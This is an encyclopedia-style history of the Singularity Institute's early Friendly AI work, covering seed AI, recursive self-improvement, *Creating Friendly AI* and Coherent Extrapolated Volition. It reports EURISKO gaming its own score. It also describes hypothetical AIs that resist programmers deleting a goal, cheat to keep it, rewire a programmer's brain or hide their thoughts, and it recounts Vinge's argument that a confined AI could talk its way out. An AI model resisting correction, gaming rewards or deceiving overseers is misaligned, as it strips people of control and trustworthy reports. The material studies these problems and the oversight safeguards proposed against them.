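# Early Friendly AI and the 2008 debate over strong recursive self-improvement

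## The Singularity Institute, its mailing lists and the idea of self-improving AI

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small American non-profit that set out in 2000 to build an artificial intelligence able to rewrite and improve itself. Its founders expected such a program to pass human ability and keep improving, so they wanted its goals to be good for people and to stay good through every rewriting. They called an AI with such goals Friendly AI. The organisation has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013.

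Recursive self-improvement is improvement that feeds back into the ability to improve. The Singularity Institute's supporters and critics used the phrase for years before they discovered, in 2008, that they meant different things by it. They argued about it on the SL4 mailing list and the blog Overcoming Bias. The disagreement mattered because the Institute's best-known forecast depends on how strong the feedback is. That forecast was that a single AI might go from roughly human ability to something far beyond it within weeks or hours.

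### Good's argument and Vinge's Singularity

The idea of self-improving AI is older than the Singularity Institute. The British mathematician and statistician I. J. Good set it out in one paragraph of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He supposed a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. He argued that, since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to explain how to keep it under control.

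Good's argument is weakest in the step from "better machines" to "explosion". A machine might need a year to design a slightly better successor, and the next improvement might be twice as hard. Good gave no rate at which one design follows another, and most of his paper is about a theory of how the brain stores memory and meaning. Much of the 2008 dispute is an attempt to supply the reasoning he left out when he wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

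Vernor Vinge was a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) called the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence "the Singularity" because existing models of the future would stop working at that point. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Besides AI, he described three routes to it: computer networks might "wake up", people might merge closely with their machines, or biologists might improve the human brain.

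Vinge also thought that Good had left out the disturbing part, which was that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He argued that locking it up would not work, because a machine that thought a million times faster than its jailers could, over years of its own time, find "helpful advice" that happened to set it free. He also distrusted built-in rules, since rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable, and competition would favour unrestricted machines. But he thought no runaway would start if engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips, because hardware progress would then level off early in the twenty-first century.

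The keenest readers of Vinge's paper were among the Extropians, a transhumanist group with a busy email list. Transhumanists hope to use technology to extend human abilities and lifespans. In 1998 several Extropians debated the paper at length, and Robin Hanson, later Yudkowsky's opponent in the blog debate, put a selection on his university web page as *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*. The philosopher Max More, a founder of the group, raised the most relevant objection here. He was sure that human-level AI would arrive but doubted that it would immediately lead to drastically superhuman AI.

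### Seed AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was eighteen and mostly self-taught, thought this was the best objection anyone had raised. He began to list the properties of a self-improving program that would decide the question, and realised that the list needed its own page. He announced the result to the Extropians that September in *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI* (Yudkowsky, 1998), describing it as "a fairly massive tome, about halfway complete".

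*Coding a Transhuman AI* was a design for what Yudkowsky called a seed AI. He announced a second version in May 2000 in a notice titled *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*, which defined a seed AI as an AI that "can understand and rewrite its own source code". It begins below human level, redesigns itself to be more intelligent, and then uses the added intelligence for the next redesign.

In a companion essay, *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) considered whether that process runs away or stalls. He described the path of a seed AI in terms of its intelligence, its computing power and its efficiency, meaning how much intelligence it gets from a given amount of computing power. More intelligence lets the program optimise its own code, which raises its efficiency and so its intelligence again. Yudkowsky put this mostly in words, but it can also be written as a series. If computing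 power is fixed and *r* is the ratio of each gain in intelligence to the one before, a first gain of 1 leads to a total gain of 1 + *r* + *r*² + …. If *r* stays at one half, the total never exceeds 2 and the program stalls, or is "bottlenecked" in his term. If *r* stays at 1 or above, every gain leads to another at least as large. Yudkowsky called the point where this begins the "Transcend Point".

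He guessed that the last serious bottleneck would be architecture. A program could write itself new abilities once it understood its own overall design, but until then it could only speed up the parts it had. His precedent was EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that improved its own rules of thumb but could not program itself for new subjects. So he expected progress to stall somewhere below human level, then make a "sharp snap upwards" that would quickly pass human level.

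Yudkowsky offered a good reply on More's behalf. All humans have roughly the same intelligence, so perhaps every mind gets stuck at human level. He answered that people do not wire their own brains. Genes and a fairly simple growth process do that, and the process gets no smarter when the person does. The human plateau is therefore poor evidence about a mind that can rewrite itself. That seems right, but it gives no reason to expect *r* above 1, only one less reason to expect a stall, and the essay does not estimate *r*. Yudkowsky said several times that More could be right. He allowed that, with an unlucky balance of hardware and efficiency, a seed AI might stay at human level through two or three doublings of computing power, for ten years at most.

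The same essay contains an early use of "takeoff", where he remarks that if he could reprogram his own neurons, he would probably cripple himself before reaching it. The word later came to mean the passage from about human level to far beyond. *AI Takeoff*, on LessWrong, the community site that Yudkowsky started in 2009, describes a soft takeoff as taking years or decades, and the LessWrong Wiki's *AI takeoff* describes a hard one as taking minutes, days or months. Yudkowsky called the hard, local kind FOOM.

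Yudkowsky defined recursive self-improvement more carefully in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, which he circulated as a draft in April 2002 and later published as a book chapter (Yudkowsky 2007). He separated any process of improvement into an improver and the material it works on. In a *weakly* self-improving process, the material builds on itself while the improver stays about the same. His examples are human culture, in which knowledge makes further knowledge easier to get but the brains doing the work have hardly changed, and biological evolution acting on the genes of early humans. In a *strongly* self-improving process, improvements to the material directly raise the intelligence of the improver. A seed AI would be strongly self-improving, but Yudkowsky thought nothing in nature was.

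The distinction weakens one popular argument for the Singularity, which extrapolates from the accelerating growth of human knowledge. That growth came from a powerful improver that stayed constant, while a seed AI would start with a very weak one that changes. Yudkowsky concluded that the analogy with culture neither guarantees even exponential progress early on nor limits later progress to an exponential rate. He expected human programmers to do nearly all the work in the early stages. If the AI had rewritten only a few of its own components, a gain in its intelligence would improve only those few. Self-improvement would become open-ended when the improvements the AI could find at one level were enough to raise it to a level where it could find new ones. Yudkowsky wrote that he had no idea where that point lay or how fast progress would be beyond it.

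By this definition, self-improvement is strong if it feeds back into the improver, however small the effect. A program that slightly improved its own improver once and then stopped would arguably qualify. Yudkowsky added conditions on size and repetition in December 2008, with the term "strong, sustained recursion".

### An institute to build one

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) had already called for an organisation to carry out the work. Yudkowsky posted the plan to three mailing lists on New Year's Day 2000. It aimed for a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005, because he feared that nanotechnological weapons could wipe out humanity and wanted AI to arrive first. Volunteers would write the core of the AI as open-source software, a commercial industry would grow up around it, and a non-profit would provide funding and a legal home.

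Yudkowsky founded that non-profit with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. On its tax forms from 2000 to 2006, the Institute gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". By the time of the founding, Yudkowsky thought a seed AI might need fewer resources than he had supposed, and he dropped most of the plan, including the industry and the open-source effort, in favour of a private research team. When the Institute received tax-exempt status in April 2001, Yudkowsky (2001) wrote in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* that its long-term purpose was to design, develop and teach the seed AI that would become the first AI beyond human level. Three years later the Institute still described itself as "devoted solely to creating the Singularity", in a passage reproduced in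 *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* (2004).

In May 2007 the Institute changed its stated mission to "developing safe, stable, and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks. The stated mission was still to develop AI, and the old one had included the word "Friendly" from the start. The official wording therefore changed less than it would have in a turn from building AI to making it safe, which Wikipedia's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* places in 2005. The Institute retreated more clearly from building AI in 2010, when it put the theory of safe self-improving AI first and added support for a wider research community.

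The Institute produced little software. It started work on Flare, a programming language for AI, in 2001 and cancelled the project in 2003. In 2008 it helped launch OpenCog, an open-source AGI project.

The Atkinses provided the first money. The technology investor Peter Thiel backed a drive that matched $100,000 of donations over the winter of 2005–06, and he joined the board of advisors during the drive. *SIAI—An Examination*, a later review of the tax filings, found that Thiel and several other large donors provided most of the revenue, and that the Institute's grants from 2002 to 2004 went to Yudkowsky for his research. The staff was tiny. Yudkowsky was the research fellow, Tyler Emerson became executive director in March 2004, and Michael Anissimov handled advocacy from that April. Ben Goertzel joined as director of research in September 2007.

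### Arguing by list and blog

Yudkowsky had started the SL4 mailing list in February 2000, some months before the Institute existed. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the highest level on his scale of how much future technology people could contemplate calmly. That level was the Singularity itself, so members could skip the introductory arguments. In October 2000, in *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?*, Yudkowsky complained that the levels measured what no longer shocked a person, but that nearly everyone used them for what a person found fascinating. He then accepted the majority's usage and said he should probably revise the document describing the levels.

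Yudkowsky also tried out the more important contrast between weak and strong self-improvement on SL4, in February 2002, two months before the draft of *Levels* appeared. In July 2006 Eric Baum, who wrote *What Is Thought?*, a book on machine intelligence, said he could see no real distinction between the two. He suggested that the top layer of a mind may be a simple, fixed piece of code that compares proposals from below and keeps whatever works. One could leave that code alone, add better layers underneath, and get just as powerful an intelligence. In Baum's view, language and culture already add such layers in people, since habits of thought such as the axiomatic method improve thinking itself and not just knowledge.

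In *Re: strong and weakly self improving processes*, Yudkowsky (2006) answered that it doesn't matter which layer does the work, as long as the whole intelligence can be applied to improving all of itself. People lack access to their own lower levels. Nobody can make their neurons run at 200 million cycles a second instead of 200 just by thinking, or move their mind onto a brain a hundred times as large. He wrote that "the further down you reach, the more power". This clearly explains how a seed AI differs from a student learning logic, but it makes the difference look more like a matter of degree than the two definitions in *Levels* did.

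He took back some of his wording in the same message. "Synergetically", which he had used in defining weak self-improvement, now struck him as a synonym for "magically". He would no longer assert that a seed AI *is* strongly self-improving, only that it should be possible to build some minds that are. The chapter appeared in the book with the old wording.

Debate in a journal would have been slower and probably tidier. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) took eleven months from submission to publication. In it, J. Storrs Hall placed the idea among its predecessors, from Alan Turing's "child machine" to the charge that indefinite self-improvement is a "bootstrap fallacy". The mailing lists had the advantage that the inventor of a term could reply to a challenge within days. But no referee asked contributors to settle on one meaning, and corrections stayed in the archive of whichever list they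 had started on.

By the mid-2000s there were more places to have the argument. Wei Dai, Rolf Nelson and Justin Corwin were among the regulars on SL4, while the AGI list attracted people trying to write general-purpose AI programs. In November 2006 Hanson launched Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors in human reasoning, and Yudkowsky became one of its main authors. It brought in economists and other readers who had never seen SL4. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the two men's posts on AI from late 2008.

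Hanson is an economist at George Mason University who approached machine intelligence as a question about economic growth. Matt Mahoney, a computer scientist known for his work on data compression, argued from information theory. Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, criticised the Institute's approach to AI goals and proposed his own. Goertzel ran an AI company, Novamente, and disagreed with Yudkowsky on many points even while working at the Institute. Tim Tyler, a British programmer, was a persistent commenter who saw self-improvement as something already under way in human technology.

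### From 2000 to December 2008

- February 2000: Yudkowsky opens SL4.
- May 2000: He releases the second version of *Coding a Transhuman AI*.
- July 2000: Yudkowsky and the Atkinses found the Singularity Institute.
- June 2001: The Institute publishes *Creating Friendly AI*, a design for goals that survive self-modification.
- April 2002: Yudkowsky announces the draft of *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* on SL4.
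- May 2004: He proposes a new account of what a Friendly AI should aim at, later called "Coherent Extrapolated Volition".
- February 2005: The Institute moves from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area.
- May 2006: The first Singularity Summit, a public conference, takes place at Stanford University.
- November 2006: Hanson launches Overcoming Bias.
- May 2007: The Institute changes its mission statement.
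- 2008: Contributors to SL4 argue over whether a program can improve itself without outside information.
- November and December 2008: Hanson and Yudkowsky debate the intelligence explosion on Overcoming Bias.

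## The 2001 design for goals that survive self-modification

A program that can rewrite all of its own code can also rewrite the part that holds its goals. Lenat reported a case of this in 1983. One of the rules that his program EURISKO invented soon earned almost the highest possible score, and Lenat found that it was cheating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. EURISKO's rules could change any of its code, including any safeguard, so Lenat eventually sealed off a small core that the rest of the program could not modify.

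Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, quoted Lenat's account and called this kind of damage "literally the oldest problem in Friendly AI". He thought a sealed core would be enough for a young AI but not for one that understood its own design. If programmers insert code that makes an AI believe the sky is green, whatever its sensors report, the AI will correct that belief once it can examine its own beliefs and see that nothing supports this one. Yudkowsky expected the same to happen to any rule that programmers impose from outside, such as the laws that Isaac Asimov's fictional robots cannot break. He wanted an AI to restore its Friendliness the way it would restore a fast sorting routine. If someone swaps the routine for a slow one, a self-improving AI will sooner or later put a fast one back, because it has its own reasons for wanting one.

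Yudkowsky began the work in September 2000 as a short companion to *Coding a Transhuman AI*. On 18 April 2001, he invited comments on a draft, in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (2001). The draft was by then more than twice as long as the rest of the parent work. Version 1.0 followed on 15 June with two endorsements at the front. Goertzel, then chief technology officer of the AI company Webmind, called it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years. K. Eric Drexler, who wrote *Engines of Creation* and chaired the Foresight Institute, said that the Singularity Institute had begun to fill one of the largest blanks in the picture of humanity's future. Both endorsements were general praise and did not discuss the design.

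### Planning for the worst case

Yudkowsky planned for AI the way a cautious engineer plans a toll bridge, by assuming ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. A cautious investor in the bridge would instead assume half the expected traffic. Yudkowsky assumed that the AI would reach superintelligence within weeks or hours, redesigning its own mind without human help, that it could hide its thoughts, and that its programmers had made fundamental philosophical mistakes. He argued that an AI that stayed Friendly under those conditions should stay Friendly under easier ones. He also thought a fast takeoff was the most likely outcome, so he didn't assume it only as a safety margin.

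The bridge comparison is imperfect because a stronger bridge carries light traffic just as well, while designing an AI for rapid self-improvement can add risks. An AI that will outpace its programmers needs to be able to correct its own morality, and that ability brings risks that a slower, supervised AI need not take. One, which Yudkowsky mentioned in passing, is that openness to philosophical argument might make the AI's morality more fragile.

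He divided the task into Friendliness content, acquisition and structure. Content is what the AI needs to decide a particular question correctly, acquisition is its ability to learn that content, and structure is what makes it want to learn. He thought acquisition was probably the hardest of the three, but that anyone who built an AI clever enough to be dangerous would already have solved most of it. He gave structure most of his attention because it was the only part specific to Friendly AI.

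Yudkowsky's working assumption about what the AI's goals should be was "volition-based Friendliness", in which the AI tries to fulfil people's requests and to prevent anyone from suffering pain, death or alteration against their will.

### Supergoals and subgoals

In this design, an AI values a supergoal for its own sake and a subgoal only as a step towards a supergoal. The AI calculates how desirable an event is from the outcomes it predicts the event will lead to. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an event has an 83% chance of leading to an outcome with a desirability of 14.81, so the event's desirability is 0.83 × 14.81, or about 12.29. If the AI learns that the event never leads to the outcome, that desirability falls to zero and the AI drops the event from its plans.

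The programmers have to follow the same logic when they add a goal. They may want the AI to spend most of its time improving itself, but only because a more capable AI could do people more good. Yudkowsky thought the AI should want to improve itself for that reason too, rather than because the programmers had taken the quick route of making self-improvement a supergoal that outranks everything else. That way, it would lose interest in self-improvement whenever this stopped serving Friendliness.

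People often asked Yudkowsky whether a subgoal such as curiosity might grow until it took over. He answered that a subgoal cannot promote itself, because a single process makes every decision and ranks the options only by how well they serve the supergoals. That is true of the program he described but not of every AI, and he allowed that in a neural network positive feedback might wipe out entire systems of thought.

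The same ranking explains why the AI would not tamper with its own supergoals. It judges any proposed edit by its current goals, and by that standard an AI with different goals would do worse. An AI with bad goals would keep them for the same reason.

### Correcting a mistaken goal

Suppose programmers give an AI three supergoals, G1, G2 and G3, where G3 is to carry out every user's request. The programmers later realize that users might ask for harmful things, so they try to delete G3.

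If the AI takes its supergoals to be correct by definition, it will stop the programmers from deleting G3. It expects its future self to fulfil all three goals if it blocks the deletion, but only two if it allows it, because that future self would ignore G3. It would do this without any fear of death or love of power. Telling it that G3 was a mistake makes no difference, because by its own standard G3 cannot be a mistake. Yudkowsky noted that a threat to destroy the AI might make it comply, but that cheating would serve its goals even better if it thought it could get away with it.

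His remedy was to make the AI uncertain about its supergoals. Under what he called *external reference semantics*, the AI treats each supergoal as a hypothesis about Friendliness, which is something outside itself that its programmers know more about than it does. The AI can then discover that G3 describes Friendliness inaccurately, and it treats whatever the programmers type as evidence about what Friendliness is.

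Yudkowsky worked out the strength of that evidence with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability when new information arrives. His example concerns any item that the AI thinks is 90% likely to be Friendly, and G3 can stand in for it here. Out of 100,000 possible situations, the AI expects the following:

| What the programmers say about G3 | G3 is right | G3 is wrong |
|---|---|---|
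| "It is Friendly" | 72,000 | 100 |
| "It is unFriendly" | 9 | 9,000 |
| Nothing | 17,991 | 900 |

When the programmers condemn G3, the AI must be in one of the 9,009 situations in the middle row. G3 is wrong in 9,000 of them, so the probability that it is right falls from 90% to 0.1%. Yudkowsky admitted to making up numbers like these, though he chose the proportions deliberately. The important number is the 9 situations in which the programmers condemn G3 even though it is right. It is small because the AI is nearly certain that its programmers would not condemn a good goal.

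This explains why the AI changes its mind once it has heard from the programmers, but it also has to want to hear from them. Yudkowsky argued that it would, because asking improves its chance of choosing correctly, from 50% to 90% in one of his examples. The same holds for G3 under made-up payoffs in which pursuing G3 is worth 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, and dropping it is worth 0. If the AI cuts the programmers off and pursues G3, it expects 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.80. If it listens, and drops G3 when they condemn it, then out of 100,000 situations it loses the benefit in 9 and avoids the harm in 9,000, so it expects (89,991 − 1,000) / 100,000, or about 0.89. The AI therefore does better to leave the programmers free to correct it, even while it thinks G3 is probably right.

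The result depends on how much the AI trusts the programmers. If it believed that they condemned one good goal in five, the 9 in the table would become 18,000. G3 would then be right in two-thirds of the situations where they condemned it, and the AI would keep pursuing it. So an AI of this kind accepts correction only as long as it expects the programmers to be right.

A young AI gets that expectation from the programmers, which Yudkowsky called "an unfortunate circularity". He thought it less serious than it looks, since the AI can check how often they are right. If they claim to be 99% sure of things but are right 80% of the time, the AI will learn to read "99%" as 80%. Programmers therefore cannot make an AI safer by exaggerating. Lying to it would be much worse, because an AI that caught them lying about something basic to its goals might doubt nearly everything they had told it, and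 even its code.

### Tracing goals to their causes

Attaching probabilities to the supergoals is not enough. If what the programmers type only raises or lowers those probabilities, the AI may end up pursuing whatever changes them. Yudkowsky illustrated the danger with four imaginary conversations in which a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy. One AI tries to turn the universe into copies of the programmer and sees no reason to let him change its mind. Another decides its real goal is his satisfaction with its goals, and offers to rewire his brain until he is satisfied. A third understands that it should do what a sane programmer intended and gladly accepts his correction, but it transformed the Midwest while they were talking. The last one checks with him before it acts, because it has learned from earlier exercises that a ten-second delay does very little harm.

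To avoid the brain-rewiring mistake, an AI has to understand why the programmer's words are evidence at all. Yudkowsky proposed that it model where the words come from. He called the causes of a person's moral judgements *shapers*. These include principles, such as treating people as equals, and habits of thought, such as expecting a reason for every exception. If the AI works out that a programmer called an act right because of a sound principle and a false factual belief, it can keep the principle, correct the belief and reach the judgement she would have reached had she known better. Yudkowsky also proposed that programmers mark judgements they feel sure of but cannot fully explain as *anchors*, so that the AI would look for the missing reasons.

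*Causal validity semantics*, which Yudkowsky had called "causal rewrite semantics" in the April draft, extends the idea from the AI's goals to its whole design. He compared it to a typist who means to write "friendly", accidentally hits *q* after the first two letters, and deletes the *q* because it did not come from the plan to write the word. The AI would see its code as the product of its programmers' intentions, and would treat typing errors, hardware faults and design errors as accidents to repair. It would take a line of code only as evidence that a programmer had once thought it a good idea. With G3, the AI could ask why the programmers had written that goal, see that they had wanted to help people and had forgotten about malicious users, and perhaps suggest the deletion before they did.

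Yudkowsky wanted the AI to be able to agree with its programmers and rebuild itself if they came to regret its entire design, including causal validity semantics. He had spent a year or two basing his own philosophy on the possibility that an objective morality exists, then given that up and returned to ordinary altruism. He hoped an AI could survive a similar upheaval.

It is hard to say what makes the original intentions valid. Yudkowsky started from the rule that an effect cannot be more valid than its cause. The chain of causes eventually leads back to lifeless chemistry, which has no intentions, and he admitted that he was "still slightly shaky on this part". His provisional answer was *renormalisation*, in which the AI uses its values as a whole to judge each part. He hoped that with enough interlocking principles, an arbitrary one could not justify itself. Thoughtful people revise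 their morals in much the same way, but still end up disagreeing even when they do it honestly.

He did not want the AI to inherit its programmers' quirks, so he proposed to base the process on what nearly all humans have in common. He imagined that if everyone's preferences were added together, selfish ones would mostly cancel out, because each favours a different person, while altruistic ones would build up like the light in a laser beam. He gave no evidence for this. A taste for revenge is also widespread, and to exclude it the AI would already need a way to tell valid shapers from invalid ones. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) complained that the Institute's early guidelines used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them.

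### Safeguards while the AI grows

A young AI would understand little of this, so Yudkowsky added safeguards for its early development and insisted that it should agree to them. A Friendly AI asked to assess another AI that is new and untested would recommend precautions. If it has no bias in its own favour, it should recommend the same precautions for itself. Yudkowsky called this agreement "unity of will", and he expected it to come more easily to AIs than to people because he regarded selfishness as a product of evolution.

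The AI would accept, for example, a rule against hiding its thoughts from the programmers. Concealment might be justified in some rare case, such as when the programmers are about to make a terrible mistake. But an AI that believes it has found such a case is more likely to have gone wrong than to be right, so a young AI should want to bind its future self. To back up this rule, Yudkowsky described a "flight recorder", which would store every input with its exact timing so that investigators could reconstruct the AI's state at any past moment. A rogue AI would then have to fool both current analysis tools and any invented later. A complete check would need as much computing as the AI had used in its life, and Yudkowsky did not expect the Institute to be able to afford one from the start. The cheaper version was a readable log of the AI's thoughts, kept in storage that the AI could not alter.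 The log would work only if it showed the intention to deceive before the deception began.

He also proposed "wisdom tournaments", in which the AI would solve problems again under handicaps such as false information, faulty hardware or temptations to do harm. He thought it "vastly unsafe" to let an altered copy of the AI run freely in such a test. His best idea was a simulated self whose every thought the real AI could watch, but he was not sure that would be enough.

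The simplest safeguard was a counter. Yudkowsky imagined a self-improving program like EURISKO that normally makes 1,000 small improvements a day. If it made 50,000 without the programmers' approval, it would stop improving itself and call them in. At 51,000 it would save its state and shut down, and for an AI of middling intelligence he suggested a separate piece of code to force a shutdown at 51,050. A more mature AI would need a reason to comply. In the design, it values self-improvement only as a route to Friendliness, and too much improvement without guidance might lead away from it, so the next improvement becomes undesirable once the limit has passed.

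Yudkowsky recommended the counter for every self-improving system, however primitive, and said it gave most of the benefit for little effort. He also pointed out that it would miss a takeoff that came from a few very good improvements. The count doesn't measure whether each improvement makes the next one larger, which in his 1998 analysis determined whether self-improvement ran away or stalled.

### Advice to other developers

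*Creating Friendly AI* was the background to the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI, the Institute's recommendations for developing such systems. Yudkowsky thought that a non-profit should give its AI as much Friendliness as the AI could use, well before it was necessary. Companies had less freedom to do this because their customers would not want a data-mining program that argued with the chief executive about layoffs.

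The Institute recommended that a company that seriously expected its AI to pass human level stay "one step in advance" on structure. For instance, external reference semantics had to be in place before the AI could work out that it ought to resist changes to its goals. For content, the Institute recommended a "90/10" policy, under which the company would supply the tenth of the content that provided nine-tenths of the benefit. The main aim for commercial systems was to keep later improvements possible. Yudkowsky advised deriving all of a program's goals from a single source, because programmers could easily turn such a system into one with many separate drives but would find the reverse much harder.

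The advice to stay one step ahead works only if a company knows when the next step will come. Yudkowsky himself wrote that when a hard takeoff becomes possible depends on computing power and the AI's skill at rewriting its code, not on how much Friendliness it contains. A company could therefore follow the advice and still be unprepared. If that happened, he wanted it to call the Institute's "Friendship Evangelist", an adviser the Institute hoped to hire. The adviser would sign any necessary confidentiality agreements and, if public panic seemed likely, tell nobody else, not even Yudkowsky.

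All of this was voluntary. Hibbard's *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) quoted Yudkowsky's prediction that any regulations from Congress would be "completely unworkable" and objected that the Institute had failed to see the importance of politics.

### How much of it was a design

A programmer in 2001 could have built the counter and the log of inputs. Yudkowsky also thought that external reference semantics could be added to any existing AI that stored its goals explicitly. That is plausible for the arithmetic but much less so for the concepts, since his diagrams have boxes with labels such as "Fulfill user requests", and he warned that each box might stand for a complex of memories and experiences. He largely left the question of how an AI would acquire such concepts to his separate theory of general intelligence. In discussing shapers and causal validity, he described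 what the AI should conclude but wrote very little about the program that would reach those conclusions. He also gave no proof that the AI's goals would survive a long series of rewrites.

Once an AI can predict everything its programmers might say, it can learn nothing more from listening to them. Yudkowsky called this point the "Bayesian Boundary". He hoped that the AI would then make whatever corrections its programmers would have made for valid reasons, but it could do that reliably only if its structure was already right by that point. He wrote that external reference semantics alone would not be sufficient, except by accident. His main conclusion was that an AI with the full structure could handle any moral problem a human could, but in April 2001 he was still calling this "very tentative".

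Readers on SL4 were still asking in June 2002 what the design meant in practice. Yudkowsky conceded that an example was "probably long overdue" and should have been in the original, and he began one in which a programmer goes over the four conversations with an AI called Aileen. In another reply, he summarized the structure as an instruction to "Be the AI that the best possible programmer would have built." In the same message he stood by volition-based Friendliness, saying it was the best model of morality that "Yudkowsky-2001" could come up with and was still current.

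In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) replaced his earlier account of what a Friendly AI should aim at, and described the new one as an update to that part of the theory. In 2001 he had called this part, the content of Friendliness, "the icing on the cake".

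## Friendly AI from 2004 to 2008

Yudkowsky soon gave up most of the 2001 design. In June 2006, Hibbard wrote that Yudkowsky surely still believed some of it. Yudkowsky replied that he could not think offhand of any positive proposal in *Creating Friendly AI* that he would call correct, except perhaps a piece of standard Bayesian mathematics. He still stood by some of its criticisms of other methods.

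In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky presented a list of three problems instead of an architecture. Developers had to keep an AI's goal fixed while it rewrote itself, choose something nice for it to do, and define the goal so that pursuing it would not wipe out humanity. He thought keeping the goal fixed was "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint" and defining it safely was the hard part. For example, an AI that valued presses of a reward button might fill the solar system with ever-larger records of its total reward.

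By December 2008, when Yudkowsky replied to Hanson's *Friendly Projects vs. Products*, he had narrowed the list to two requirements. An AI needed exactly the right values, and it had to keep them while it modified itself. He had once found the problem fairly straightforward, but he now said that both requirements called for new mathematics.

### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky published his answer to the question of values, "Collective Volition", in 2004. He announced it in *Update to Friendly AI theory* (2004), joking that if he heard no objections before the Singularity, he would assume the entire human species agreed.

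Yudkowsky began with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his *volition*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to take box B. A friend can easily see this. It is far harder to say what Fred would want from an AI if he has never heard of one, because he would first need years of education, which might make him a rather different person.

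Yudkowsky wanted the AI to make this kind of prediction for everyone. It would work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and if they had spent longer growing up together. The condition about being the people we wished we were applies to cases like Fred's decision to murder Steve. Fred justifies the decision by saying that Steve hurts others, but his real motive is hatred. He believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his own. Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of Fred's volition, because Fred would be horrified by it if he had less hatred.

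He proposed three rough measures of how far to trust such a prediction. *Spread* is how unpredictable the answer is. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone will complain whether or not he gets a banana. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the answer to the person as he is now.

In this scheme, coherence means strong agreement between many people's extrapolated wishes, with little muddle or spread and no strong opposition. A majority would not always prevail, since a firm preference held by 10% of humanity might cancel a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Yudkowsky also wanted objections to carry more weight than requests. If people's distant future selves had an 80% chance of prizing cheesecake for reasons nobody today could follow, that would be a poor reason to fill the world with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes.

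In the essay, he said that he had partly withdrawn these rules two days after writing them. If every change needed broad agreement, people might be stuck with the programmers' first attempt. He stressed that the extrapolation was only an "initial dynamic", meant to find out what people would like to replace it with. They might choose a different AI, a constitution or no AI at all. When Michael Roy Ames suggested on SL4 that the collective volition was data for the AI to consult, Yudkowsky disagreed, saying that the AI would define itself as an approximation to that volition and so would have no separate purpose for the data to serve.

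The essay gives no algorithm for extrapolating volition. Yudkowsky wrote that the AI takes what it knows about an example person, Fred, does "something complicated", and produces his volition. He admitted that the technical challenge might be too hard. One difficulty is that a detailed enough model of a person might itself be a person. He hoped that the AI could predict populations instead of modeling individuals in such detail. For example, it might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree with some proposition. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI was to call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

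### When extrapolated wishes conflict

Some disagreements would disappear in the extrapolation because they rest on factual mistakes, bad reasoning or impulses that people would rather not have. Yudkowsky also returned to his 2001 laser analogy, arguing that the mutual hatred of Catholics and Protestants cancels out, while wishes like those of Gandhi, who loved everyone, add up. But hatreds cancel only when the two sides are about equally strong, so if most of the world despised one small minority, that hatred would add up too.

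Yudkowsky himself considered a similar case, in which 80% of humanity turn out to be selfish when extrapolated and 20% care about fairness. The 80% might adopt a rule that anyone may do anything with their own computing power, including creating conscious beings and torturing them, since the majority would lose nothing by it. They might also rewrite the process so that it ignored the other 20%. He called this "a real possibility" and refused to rule it out in advance.

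Yudkowsky's reason was that programmers have no special moral authority. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers building a superintelligence and afraid of getting it wrong. He would advise them not to write their own principles into it, so he felt bound to follow the same advice. Christian Rovner told him that the 80% case made him very uncomfortable, though he could not say why. Yudkowsky suggested that Rovner believed some things are wrong whatever the majority thinks, but argued that an AI could learn about inalienable rights only from the people who believe in them. Rovner then decided that he was really worried the process could coerce individuals. Yudkowsky saw no way to prevent this without taking over the world himself, and said that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

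Humans would keep only a veto. A "Last Judge", chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, might look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The programmers could switch the AI off but not steer it, and Yudkowsky would allow them about three attempts with different starting rules. He argued that any good future would contain things that horrify people today, just as the America of 2000 would have horrified many Americans of 1800. The judge would therefore have the very hard task of telling shocking improvements from shocking mistakes, but extrapolation was supposed to be necessary because nobody alive can do that reliably.

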